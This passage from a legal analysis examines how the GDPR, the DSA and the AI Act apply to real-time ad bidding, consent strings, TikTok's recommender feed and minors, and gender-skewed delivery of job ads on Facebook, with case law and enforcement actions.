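6. The exchange picks the winner, and the page displays an advertisement for running shoes.

Once she has answered the banner, the auction itself takes less than 200 milliseconds.

The companies learn different things about her. The news site knows what she reads, and the exchange reads the cookie data and fills in the bid request. Under OpenRTB, the industry's standard protocol, a bid request may contain her identifier, her browser, and details of her device and its location, as well as her year of birth, gender and interests if known. Every demand-side platform the exchange contacts receives this data, even if it loses the auction or never bids. The advertiser may see only a report on how its campaign performed.

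Casaburo cites an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that companies collect and share data on people's online behaviour 197 billion times a day in Europe, and that more than 1,000 firms take part. The group calls this the biggest data breach ever recorded. The phrase is polemical, because a breach is usually an accident and this system works as designed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) object to the design itself in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, first published in 2022. They conclude that real-time bidding is structurally difficult to reconcile with the GDPR's rules on legal basis, transparency and security. The consent string specifies what a recipient may do with the data but cannot prevent other uses, and nobody can retrieve the data once it has been shared.

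### Several controllers for one auction

The GDPR allows for joint controllers, who decide together why and how to use personal data. Article 26 requires them to agree on who performs which duty, and people can exercise their rights against any of them. Joint controllers do not need identical aims. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The Court of Justice held that the shop was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, since both benefited and the shop had made the collection possible. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

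Casaburo applies this reasoning to each operation in the auction. The news site and the exchange are joint controllers for reading the cookies and creating the bid request, because the exchange supplies the technology and the site chooses to use it and can remove it. The site shares responsibility for sending the request to bidders only if it can influence which data are sent or who receives them. The advertiser and the demand-side platform are joint controllers for receiving the request and using the data. Although the advertiser never handles the data, it starts the campaign and can end it.

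Her treatment of the intermediaries is more debatable. She considers that the supply-side platform has no role under the GDPR, since it only connects the publisher to the exchange, and that the data exchange is only a processor when it sells data to bidders. But one firm often runs both the supply-side platform and the exchange. She also accepts that a data exchange probably has a purpose of its own if it also receives data back from bidders.

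On this analysis, a publisher with no say over who receives the bid request is not responsible for sending it, though it remains responsible for starting the process. Oddly, a small news site can therefore reduce its responsibility by accepting whatever terms the exchange offers.

### IAB Europe and the consent string

The companies in the auction need a common way to record consent. IAB Europe, an industry association, launched its Transparency and Consent Framework for this purpose in April 2018. The framework sets rules for the consent banner, the consent string that records a user's choices, and how companies store and pass on that string. In January 2024, Google began requiring publishers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom that carry its advertisements to use a consent platform it had certified.

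After complaints in several countries, the Belgian Data Protection Authority took the lead because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. On 2 February 2022 it fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present an action plan. The authority made three findings that IAB Europe contested: the consent string is personal data, IAB Europe is a joint controller for it, and IAB Europe is also a joint controller for what companies then do based on it, such as personalised advertising.

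IAB Europe argued that it had only written a standard. It said it did not see the strings and could not link them to anyone, because only the participating companies held the IP addresses. The Belgian court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled in case C-604/22 on 7 March 2024.

The Court held that a consent string is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, connect it with an identifier such as the IP address of the person's device. The string contains an individual's preferences, and the address makes it possible to tell whose they are. ICLR's *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) reports that the Court thought IAB Europe appeared to have such means, because its rules obliged the participants to give it information. The association did not have to be able to make the connection on its own.

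To assess joint control, the Court looked at IAB Europe's influence over others' use of data. A standard-setter is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so determines, with its members, why and how the data is processed. IAB Europe's framework set binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and distributing the consent data. But this joint control "does not extend automatically" to later processing by third parties, such as targeted advertising, according to the ruling reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-604/22 / Judgment* (2024).

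IAB Europe warned in *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) that such a broad idea of control would make it harder for any organisation to develop standards, since every standard-setter wants its standard to be useful. The Court's test is narrower than this suggests. An engineering body that publishes a file format and lets others use it as they like would probably not meet the test. IAB Europe, however, could enforce its rules against participants, and the Brussels court later relied on that fact.

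That court, the Market Court, confirmed on 14 May 2025 that the string is personal data and that IAB Europe is a joint controller for it. It found that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing these consent records and had not told internet users about the processing. IAB Europe had also failed to carry out a DPIA or appoint a data protection officer, and had breached its security duties.

The court confirmed the fine against IAB Europe, but the Belgian Data Protection Authority and the complainants' lawyers describe the rest of the ruling differently. In *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the authority says that the court annulled its decision for procedural reasons but endorsed its reasoning. In *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*, the lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, say that the court annulled only three points, two of which were gaps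 in the authority's reasoning that the court filled itself.

On the third point, which matters more for the auction, the court rejected the finding that IAB Europe was a joint controller for processing entirely within OpenRTB. The complainants had not argued this, and the authority had produced no evidence for it and had given contradictory reasoning. The case therefore does not settle who is responsible for the bid requests.

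In January 2026, the Market Court annulled the authority's 2023 approval of IAB Europe's action plan. According to IAB Europe (2026), several measures in the plan rested on the wider responsibility that the court had since rejected, and the authority had approved the plan without hearing the association. The authority must now decide again. The Belgian cases concerned version 2.0 of the framework. Since version 2.2, of May 2023, companies can no longer claim legitimate interests for the purposes that cover profiling and personalisation and must ask for consent.

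### Criteo and consent collected by others

IAB Europe is responsible only for the string, so the companies that act on it are responsible for their own use of the data. Criteo, a French company, does the job of the shop's advertising company in the Lyon example. Its cookie records what people look at on its partners' sites. Lewis Silkin's *Criteo fined €40 million by the CNIL* (2023) explains that Criteo analyses these records to work out which advertiser and product to show a person, and uses the result to decide what to bid.

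Criteo has no contact with the people it tracks. It expected its partners, which run the websites and show the banners, to obtain consent. Privacy International and noyb complained about the company in 2018, and on 15 June 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it €40 million.

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a controller that relies on consent must be able to prove it. CNIL's *Personalised advertising* (2023) lists Criteo's failure to verify that people had consented as one of the main reasons for the fine. The CNIL accepted that Criteo's partners were the right ones to ask people for consent. But Criteo's contracts did not oblige the partners to supply proof of consent, and Criteo had not audited them before the investigation. Bird & Bird's *CNIL fines adtech company Criteo €40 million* concludes that such a contract clause is key, though a clause alone is unlikely to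 be enough if nobody checks whether partners comply with it.

The CNIL also found that Criteo told people too little, did not fully respect their right of access, and had an inadequate agreement with its joint controllers. When someone withdrew consent or asked for erasure, Criteo stopped showing them personalised advertisements, so the request seemed to have worked, but it kept their identifier. *French supreme court upholds €40M GDPR fine against Criteo over advertising cookies* (Bateman, 2026) adds that Criteo went on using such identifiers to improve its algorithms.

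The CNIL's rapporteur had proposed a fine of €60 million. Criteo asked for less because it had made a profit of only €10 million in 2022. The final fine was about 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. In setting it, the CNIL took into account that Criteo held about 370 million identifiers across the EU and that its whole business depends on processing data at this scale.

Criteo appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which upheld the entire fine on 4 March 2026. The judges rejected Criteo's argument that its tracking data were anonymous, because comparing a person's browsing history with other data could reveal their identity. PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine* (2026) reports that privacy lawyers dispute whether the evidence justified the full amount.

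### Grindr and the name of an app

Sometimes the name of the app that sends the data is itself sensitive. Grindr is a dating app mainly for gay, bisexual and transgender people. In 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that Grindr was passing users' location, IP addresses and advertising identifiers to commercial partners, along with the fact that they used the app. The Norwegian data protection authority fined the company 65 million kroner, about €5.5 million.

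Norway's Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld the NOK 65 million fine against Grindr on 21 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* summarises the court's reasons. Advertisers can see from an app's identifier which app a person is using, and in Grindr's case that reveals sexual orientation, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects. Users had not validly consented, because Grindr had made consent a condition of using the app. Grindr did not appeal further.

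Advertising partners routinely receive app identifiers from thousands of apps. A weather app's identifier reveals almost nothing about the user, but one from a dating, pregnancy or addiction app can bring the whole message under Article 9. Grindr was at the start of the chain, like Criteo's partners, and was liable for the data it sent out, whatever the recipients did with it.

### Codes instead of names

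Most companies in the auction know a person only by a number. The GDPR calls data pseudonymous if linking them to a person requires additional information that is kept separately, such as a list matching codes to names. It treats pseudonymous data as personal, though a judgment of September 2025 complicated this rule.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with random codes and passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

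In case C-413/23 P, *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that comments expressing personal opinions relate to the people who wrote them. Coded data are personal for a recipient only if that recipient can reasonably identify the person, so the same file can be personal data for the sender and not for the recipient. But as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains, the duty to tell people who will receive their data is judged from the sender's viewpoint when it collects the data, a point that favoured the EDPS. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation has the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

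A demand-side platform might now argue that it holds only numbers, which are not personal data in its hands. IAB Europe had already read the 2024 judgment this way, observing that data can be personal for one company and not for another. The argument is weak for a company that tracks individuals. Deloitte received comments with codes it could not link to the people who wrote them, whereas a bidder receives an identifier together with an IP address, a location and a browser, and matches them to a history it has built up over months. Recital 26 of the GDPR counts "singling out" a person as a way of identifying them, and a bidder singles people out to decide how much to bid to show each of them an ad.

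The ruling helps companies further from the individual. If the Lyon shop sends a consultant a table of purchases under random codes that change every month, with no device data, the consultant may hold no personal data. The shop still holds personal data and must tell its customers who the recipient is.

### The same chain under the AI Act

The AI Act does not regulate the auction itself, so its roles apply to particular pieces of software. The most important is the bidding model, which a demand-side platform uses to estimate how likely a person is to click or buy and to set its bid accordingly. A model that learns to make these estimates from past auctions is very likely an AI system under the Act.

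A demand-side platform that develops its own bidding model and runs it under its own name is the provider and, because it uses the system, also a deployer. If staff at the shop placing the ad log in to the platform, choose the audience and set the budget, there is a good argument that the shop is also a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. If the shop only supplies a picture and pays the bill, the platform is probably the only deployer. On Casaburo's analysis, this difference does not decide the shop's GDPR role, because in both cases the shop launched the campaign and can stop it.

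| Company | GDPR role | AI Act role for the bidding model |
|---|---|---|
| IAB Europe | Joint controller for the consent string | None |
| News site | Joint controller for reading cookies and creating the bid request | None |
| Ad exchange | Controller, jointly with the news site for at least part of the process | None, unless it also supplies or uses the model |
| Demand-side platform | Controller, jointly with the advertiser | Provider if it developed the model, deployer if it uses it |
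| Advertiser | Joint controller for the use of the data | Deployer if it operates the system itself |
| Data exchange | Controller for its own collection; processor, on Casaburo's view, when it sells data to bidders | None |
| Software firm that only licenses out a model | None, if it handles no personal data | Provider |

Criteo has far more duties under the GDPR than under the AI Act. Under the GDPR it must be able to prove consent, inform people, give them their data on request, erase the data when the law requires it, and agree with its partners on who does what. It paid €40 million for failing in these duties. Under the AI Act it is very probably both provider and deployer of its bidding software, but that software is not high-risk when used for ordinary product advertising, so Criteo would have to do almost nothing beyond supporting its staff's AI literacy. If it used generative software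 to make the pictures in its advertisements, the transparency duties in Article 50 could apply, but they cover the pictures and not the profiles used for targeting.

The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026), published on 29 October, found that much innovation in this market no longer fits the aims of EU law on privacy, user safety and fair competition. It warns that growing use of AI could make this worse, and points to gaps in the EU's rules on transparency and user control.

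A firm can also be a provider under the AI Act without having duties under the GDPR, for example if it builds a bidding model from synthetic data and licenses it to a demand-side platform. If the firm starts to receive live auction data to improve the model for all its clients, it probably becomes a controller for that use, although its role under the AI Act stays the same. Contracts may label a company "provider" or "deployer", but a data protection authority will still ask which company decided why and how to use the data.

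## TikTok's feed, children and the ban on manipulation

Meta and Criteo profile people to sell advertising. TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, does too, but it profiles people mainly to choose which video to show them next. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), 170 million people in the EU use the app. TikTok accepts users from the age of 13.

### How the feed learns

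Suppose a 13-year-old girl in Turin opens TikTok. Its main page, the For You feed, plays one video after another without her having to search or follow anyone. She swipes away a football clip after six seconds, then watches a video about loneliness to the end and lets it play again. She has typed nothing, but TikTok now has a record of how long she watched each video and which ones she skipped or replayed.

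A recommender system, the software that selects and ranks content for each user, learns from such records in roughly this way:

1. It compares her record with those of other users and looks for videos that people with similar records watched to the end.
2. From these it picks some candidates and predicts how she will react to each one.
3. It combines the predictions into a score and plays the video with the highest score.
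4. It adds her reaction to the record and starts again.

A simplified score might be the expected viewing time in seconds, plus 20 times the probability of a replay, plus 10 times the probability of a "like". Suppose the system predicts she will watch the next football clip for 6 seconds, with a 2 percent chance of a replay and a 10 percent chance of a like. The clip scores 6 + 0.4 + 1 = 7.4. For another video about loneliness, it predicts 27 seconds, a 30 percent chance of a replay and a 2 percent chance of a like, which makes 27 + 6 + 0.2 = 33.2. The system shows her the loneliness video, although she is five times as likely to like the football clip. Real systems use many more signals, but they also rank content by predicted reactions. Nobody at the company has to decide that she should see sad videos, and the ranking does not require information about what the videos are about.

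This is profiling even if TikTok never shows her an advertisement, because the system uses her data to predict how long she will watch. A feed that showed the same popular videos to everyone in Italy would not be profiling.

TikTok therefore needs a legal basis for the feed as well as for its advertising. It could argue that the profiling is necessary for its contract with users because they sign up for a personalised feed. But the Court of Justice doubted this argument in Meta's case, and EU law now requires TikTok to offer a feed without profiling, which makes it harder to call the profiling indispensable. Records of watching videos about depression may also count as sensitive data, like the Lyon shopper's visit to the glucose meter, and TikTok would then probably need explicit consent for them.

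### The Irish decision of 2023

The best-known GDPR decision on TikTok and children did not settle these questions. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2023) fined the company €345 million for how it handled children's data between 31 July and 31 December 2020. The regulator opened the inquiry on its own initiative and examined account settings, age checks at registration and what TikTok told young users.

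The regulator's main finding was that TikTok made the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds public by default, so anyone could see what they posted. It found breaches of data minimisation, security, and the duty in Article 25 to build data protection into a product's design and defaults. It also found that TikTok had explained the settings poorly to children.

Two findings concerned age more directly. Some children under 13 opened accounts although TikTok's rules barred them, and the public setting exposed them too. The "Family Pairing" function let an adult link their account to a child's, but TikTok did not make sure the adult was a parent or guardian, as Agence Europe's *TikTok fined €345 million in EU* explains.

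The Irish regulator circulated a draft decision in September 2022, which found that TikTok's age checks did not breach Article 25. The Italian authority objected to that finding. The Berlin authority wanted a further finding that TikTok had used "dark patterns", meaning screens that steer people towards a choice that suits the company. The EDPB settled the dispute in August 2023. It agreed with Berlin about two pop-ups that nudged children towards public accounts and public videos, and ordered the Irish regulator to add a finding that TikTok had breached the fairness principle. It seriously doubted that the age checks were effective but had too little information to find a breach.

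The decision concerned who could see children on TikTok. The regulator did not examine which videos the feed showed them, and it did not rule on TikTok's legal basis for profiling minors, how long the company may keep their viewing records, or whether the feed's choice of videos is fair to them.

TikTok sued the EDPB in the EU's General Court in October 2023. It argued that the EDPB exceeded its powers, infringed TikTok's right to good administration and misjudged the pop-ups, and that the dispute procedure itself is unlawful (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-1030/23*, 2023).

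For a time it seemed doubtful that the judges would consider these arguments, because the General Court had dismissed a similar action by WhatsApp as inadmissible in December 2022. The Court of Justice overturned that order on 10 February 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice upholds WhatsApp's appeal* reported. According to Privacy World's *EDPB binding decisions can be challenged directly by organizations before EU courts* (2026), the EDPB's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it was final and bound the Irish regulator, which had no discretion over the points the decision settled.

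The same reasoning should help TikTok, since the EDPB required the Irish regulator to make the fairness finding. The General Court appears not to have ruled yet. Even if TikTok wins, the ruling would mainly put that finding at risk, because the Irish regulator had proposed the others itself.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs online intermediaries and has applied in full since February 2024. It imposes extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission supervises how they carry out these duties. Three of its rules restrict profiling directly.

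- **Minors (Article 28(2)):** an online platform may not show a person advertisements based on profiling if it knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor.
- **Sensitive data (Article 26(3)):** an online platform may not show anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data.
- **Choice of feed (Article 38):** a very large platform must offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling.

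TikTok may not use the fact that the girl in Turin watches football clips to show her an advertisement for football boots. It may still show her that advertisement next to a football clip, because the placement depends on the video and not on her. Article 28(3) weakens the rule because it does not oblige platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a 13-year-old who registers as a 19-year-old may still get advertisements based on profiling.

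The DSA's ban on using sensitive data for advertising is stricter than the GDPR, which can allow such advertising with explicit consent. The EDPB confirms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, that the DSA ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and a valid exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The shoe shop in Lyon can still ask for consent, because it does not publish content for its users and so is not an online platform.

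Under the DSA, TikTok must offer the girl a feed without profiling, which shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, but she has to select it. Unless she does, the DSA allows TikTok to profile her to choose the videos in her feed, though not the advertisements.

To make this choice a real one, the EDPB says platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the profiled feed. While the other feed is on, platforms should also stop collecting and using data to profile the user. Otherwise, a platform could keep building the profile in the background and resume where it had stopped. After consulting on its draft, the EDPB also addressed whether a platform must keep to a user's choice until the user changes it.

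Protecting minors is difficult because a platform has to know which users are minors. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's duty to protect them can be a legal basis for checking age, if the check is necessary and proportionate. But it says platforms should avoid methods that identify users unambiguously, and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of this duty alone. Companies objected that they need the age to adapt settings as children grow up. In the final text, the EDPB conceded that another legal basis may justify storing it.

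### When showing a video is a "decision"

In the most contested sentence of its guidelines, the EDPB writes that showing someone specific content through a recommender system may be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, especially if it can have serious consequences for the person.

One football clip has no such consequences, but a long run of videos about self-harm, shown to a child who is already depressed, might. If it did, TikTok would need the child's explicit consent, a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that permits it. If TikTok relied on consent or a contract, it would also have to offer human review. Under Recital 71, such decisions should not concern children.

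According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, business associations and companies sent 18 of the 33 contributions, and Article 22 was one of their main concerns. They argued that a restrictive reading of the GDPR would endanger innovation in how platforms select content. Civil society groups pointed to the risks of personalising content for so many people at once. The EDPB added that not all recommender systems pose risks, but it kept the sentence about Article 22.

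The EDPB's reading is reasonable for extreme cases, but it would be hard to apply. Article 22 was written for single decisions, such as refusing a loan, whereas the harm from a feed comes from hundreds of small selections. A user who wanted to contest a decision would first have to identify a specific video.

### The Commission's case against the feed

Data protection authorities have not yet ruled on the feed, but the Commission has challenged it under the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks from the design of their recommender systems, and to take effective measures against them. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. It closed the part on advertising transparency in December 2025 after TikTok made commitments, according to the law firm Schjødt in *Addictive platform design under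 DSA scrutiny*. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings about the design of the service.

In preliminary findings on 6 February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argues that constant "rewards" of new content put users into "autopilot mode", which can lead to compulsive behaviour. According to the Commission, TikTok ignored signs of such behaviour in its own risk assessment, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for many parents. It wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective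 breaks and adapting the recommender system.

TikTok still lets minors choose a public account, which people without a TikTok account may be able to view, and it can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, published on 24 July 2026, the European Commission asks TikTok to make minors' accounts visible by default only to people they have accepted, and to stop recommending minors' videos in the feed. The dispute is now about letting minors choose a public account, rather than the default public setting that the Irish regulator objected to for 2020.

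On 6 November the European Commission turned to how the feed selects videos. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission warns that this can harm people if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The girl in Turin may enter this "rabbit hole" after replaying one video. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, notes that Amnesty International had described the same effect in two studies of children who engaged with videos about mental health.

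TikTok acknowledges part of the problem in the risk report it published in 2025, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. The company accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even if each video follows TikTok's rules. To counter this, it uses "dispersion models" that avoid playing a series of similar videos on certain themes. It rates the remaining risk as medium.

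Isola doubts that the evidence supports this rating. TikTok does not state how much repetition it tolerates. It also cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the dispersion models deal with videos that do not break them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number of removals whether a child still gets a fifth sad video in a row.

In February, TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*). In November, it called the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

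The findings are preliminary, and TikTok may inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. The law firm Slaughter and May asks how platforms can comply while still pursuing the legitimate commercial aim of attracting users. The question is fair, because neither the DSA nor the Commission has set a number of hours or videos at which engagement becomes addiction.

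### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Like Meta's advertising software, TikTok's For You feed is almost certainly an AI system, with the company as both provider and deployer. Recommending videos is not one of the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III, so the provisions of the AI Act that could matter most are two of the prohibitions in Article 5.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
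|---|---|---|
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | The same |
| Choice | The person's ability to make an informed decision suffers appreciably, and they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
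| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

A subliminal technique works below conscious perception, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. "Purposefully manipulative" is the hardest term to interpret, because it seems to require human intent. In its non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, first published in February 2025, the Commission considers that a system can use such techniques even if no human intended it, for example because it learned them in training.

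Under both prohibitions, a company need not intend to distort behaviour, since the effect is enough. Recital 29 makes an exception for distortion caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. Under the same Recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The Commission takes the same view of personalised recommendations that work transparently and leave users in control.

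Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Recital 29 also covers harm that accumulates over time, the kind critics attribute to feeds.

The guidelines give several examples close to profiling. An AI system that targets people in poor districts who are in financial distress with advertisements for predatory loans exploits their economic situation. A game that analyses each child's behaviour and offers personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play exploits children's age. The Commission lists addiction, lack of sleep and poor school results among the harms. A music service that recommends songs to match a listener's mood but avoids too many depressing ones falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

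### Applying the bans to a 13-year-old

The game in the Commission's example is the closest comparison to the girl's feed. TikTok also analyses the girl's behaviour, and she cannot predict whether the next swipe will bring something good. But the example assumes that the game is highly addictive by design and already known to harm children, and a regulator would have to prove both about TikTok.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is hard to apply to the feed. The videos are not subliminal, and playing them in an order the user would not have chosen is not obviously deception. Infinite scroll might count as manipulative, but TikTok could reply that everyone can see how it works. The regulator would also have to show that the user took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Staying for another hour could be that decision. In consumer law, the Commission already treats continuing to use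 a service as a decision that unfair practices can distort.

Article 5(1)(b) suits the case better because it requires neither a special technique nor an impaired decision. The girl is 13, and the Commission counts everyone under 18 as potentially vulnerable because of their age. The dispute would be over whether TikTok "exploits" that vulnerability. TikTok could argue that its software is designed for the same goal when the user is 40 and does not single out children. The counterargument is that software that learns separately from each user will also learn from a child's weaker self-control, even if it does not label it as such.

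A regulator could prove distorted behaviour by comparing minors who use the profiled feed with similar minors who use the non-profiled feed that Article 38 of the DSA requires. It could measure how long each group stays and how often they watch after midnight. Minors who choose different feeds may also differ in other ways, so an experiment that assigns feeds at random would be more reliable. Large platforms routinely run such experiments on design changes, so TikTok may already have useful results.

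Harm would be the hardest element to prove. Unhappy teenagers may look for sad videos, so the fact that they watch more of them does not show that the videos made them unhappy. Sleep, school, family and other apps also affect mood, and TikTok records viewing time but not depression, so it would rarely be possible to separate the causes for one child. Because the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", a regulator can rely on risks to a group and does not have to wait for an injury. But the regulator would still need research that connects this design, rather than social media in general, to serious harm.

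A breach is easier to prove under the DSA than under the AI Act. The Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or took inadequate measures against it, which it can do from the company's own reports. It does not have to prove that the feed distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. The maximum fine is also nearly as high as under the AI Act. It is therefore understandable that the Commission has pursued the feed under the DSA.

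### Two proposals on compulsive design

In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on how platforms should protect minors under the DSA, but the European Parliament noted in a resolution that they are not binding and should do more about addictive design, profiling and engagement-based recommendations. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliamentary committee pushes for tougher rules* (2025), a parliamentary committee had gone further, asking for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors and stronger enforcement of the AI Act against manipulation. The Commission has since proposed two laws, which *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

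The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would apply to social media, games, app stores and AI chatbots. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. This test does not require significant harm, the requirement that makes Article 5 of the AI Act so hard to use. The girl in Turin would also lose her ordinary account. At 13 and 14, she could have only a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with limits on features, contacts and screen time.

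The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) goes through it article by article. Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader, not only online platforms. Article 12 would extend the DSA's two advertising bans to every trader, so the shop in Lyon could apparently no longer use an inference about diabetes to target advertisements, even with the customer's consent. Article 13 would ban personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

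Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal would require services to let adults disable features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them for that purpose or could reasonably foresee the effect. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The Commission's criticism of TikTok's screen-time tools supports her view, since it found that tools people have to operate themselves did little to reduce compulsive use. The proposal is also narrower than the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, which included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities.

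Parliament and Council still have to negotiate the Digital Fairness Act, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. A child who is 13 now will probably be at least 15 by then, and the KIDS Act would let children open an ordinary account without their parents' permission from the age of 15.

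## Job advertisements on Facebook: when ad targeting becomes high-risk

Meta's software is probably a high-risk system under the AI Act when it places job advertisements, because Annex III names targeted job advertisements. The Act imposes almost no requirements on the same software when it places an advertisement for running shoes. Targeting affects who applies for a job, since people rarely apply for vacancies they have never seen. Several tests have found that Facebook shows some vacancies almost only to men and others almost only to women, even if the advertiser did not ask for this.

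### Neutral settings and skewed audiences

In 2021 Global Witness, a British campaign organisation, paid Facebook to show real job advertisements to users in the United Kingdom. It did not specify a gender and let Facebook's software choose who saw them. In 2023 it published the results of similar tests in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the only condition was that viewers had to be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Facebook then looked for the people in this group who were most likely to click on the link.

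The French and Dutch advertisements ran for two days at a time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed, and their pictures and wording favoured neither gender, a lawyer for the women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Ekklesia reported the main results of the second round, shown here beside the British ones.

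| Vacancy | Test | People who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | United Kingdom, 2021 | 96% men |
| Pilot | United Kingdom, 2021 | 75% men |
| Nursery nurse | United Kingdom, 2021 | 95% women |
| Psychologist | United Kingdom, 2021 | 77% women |
| Mechanic | Six countries, 2023 | 90.9% men |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries, 2023 | 78.6% women |
| Chef | Netherlands, 2023 | 79% men |
| Receptionist | Netherlands, 2023 | 97% women |

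These tests were small, and the percentages are not adjusted for who uses Facebook in each country. That hardly matters for the British mechanic vacancy, because women make up over 40 percent of Facebook's users in Britain but only 4 percent of the people who saw the ad. It matters more where the gaps are smaller. In India, women were 39 percent of the people who saw the psychologist vacancy, which may still be more than their share of Facebook users there, since most are men. The Indian result may therefore not be a reversal of the European pattern.

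A team of journalists had found much the same in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, they advertised six kinds of job, targeting only by area and always using the masculine form of the job title. Facebook still showed the childcare vacancies almost exclusively to women and the truck driver vacancies almost exclusively to men, according to Journalismfund. The journalists also saw the effect on Google, possibly to a lesser extent.

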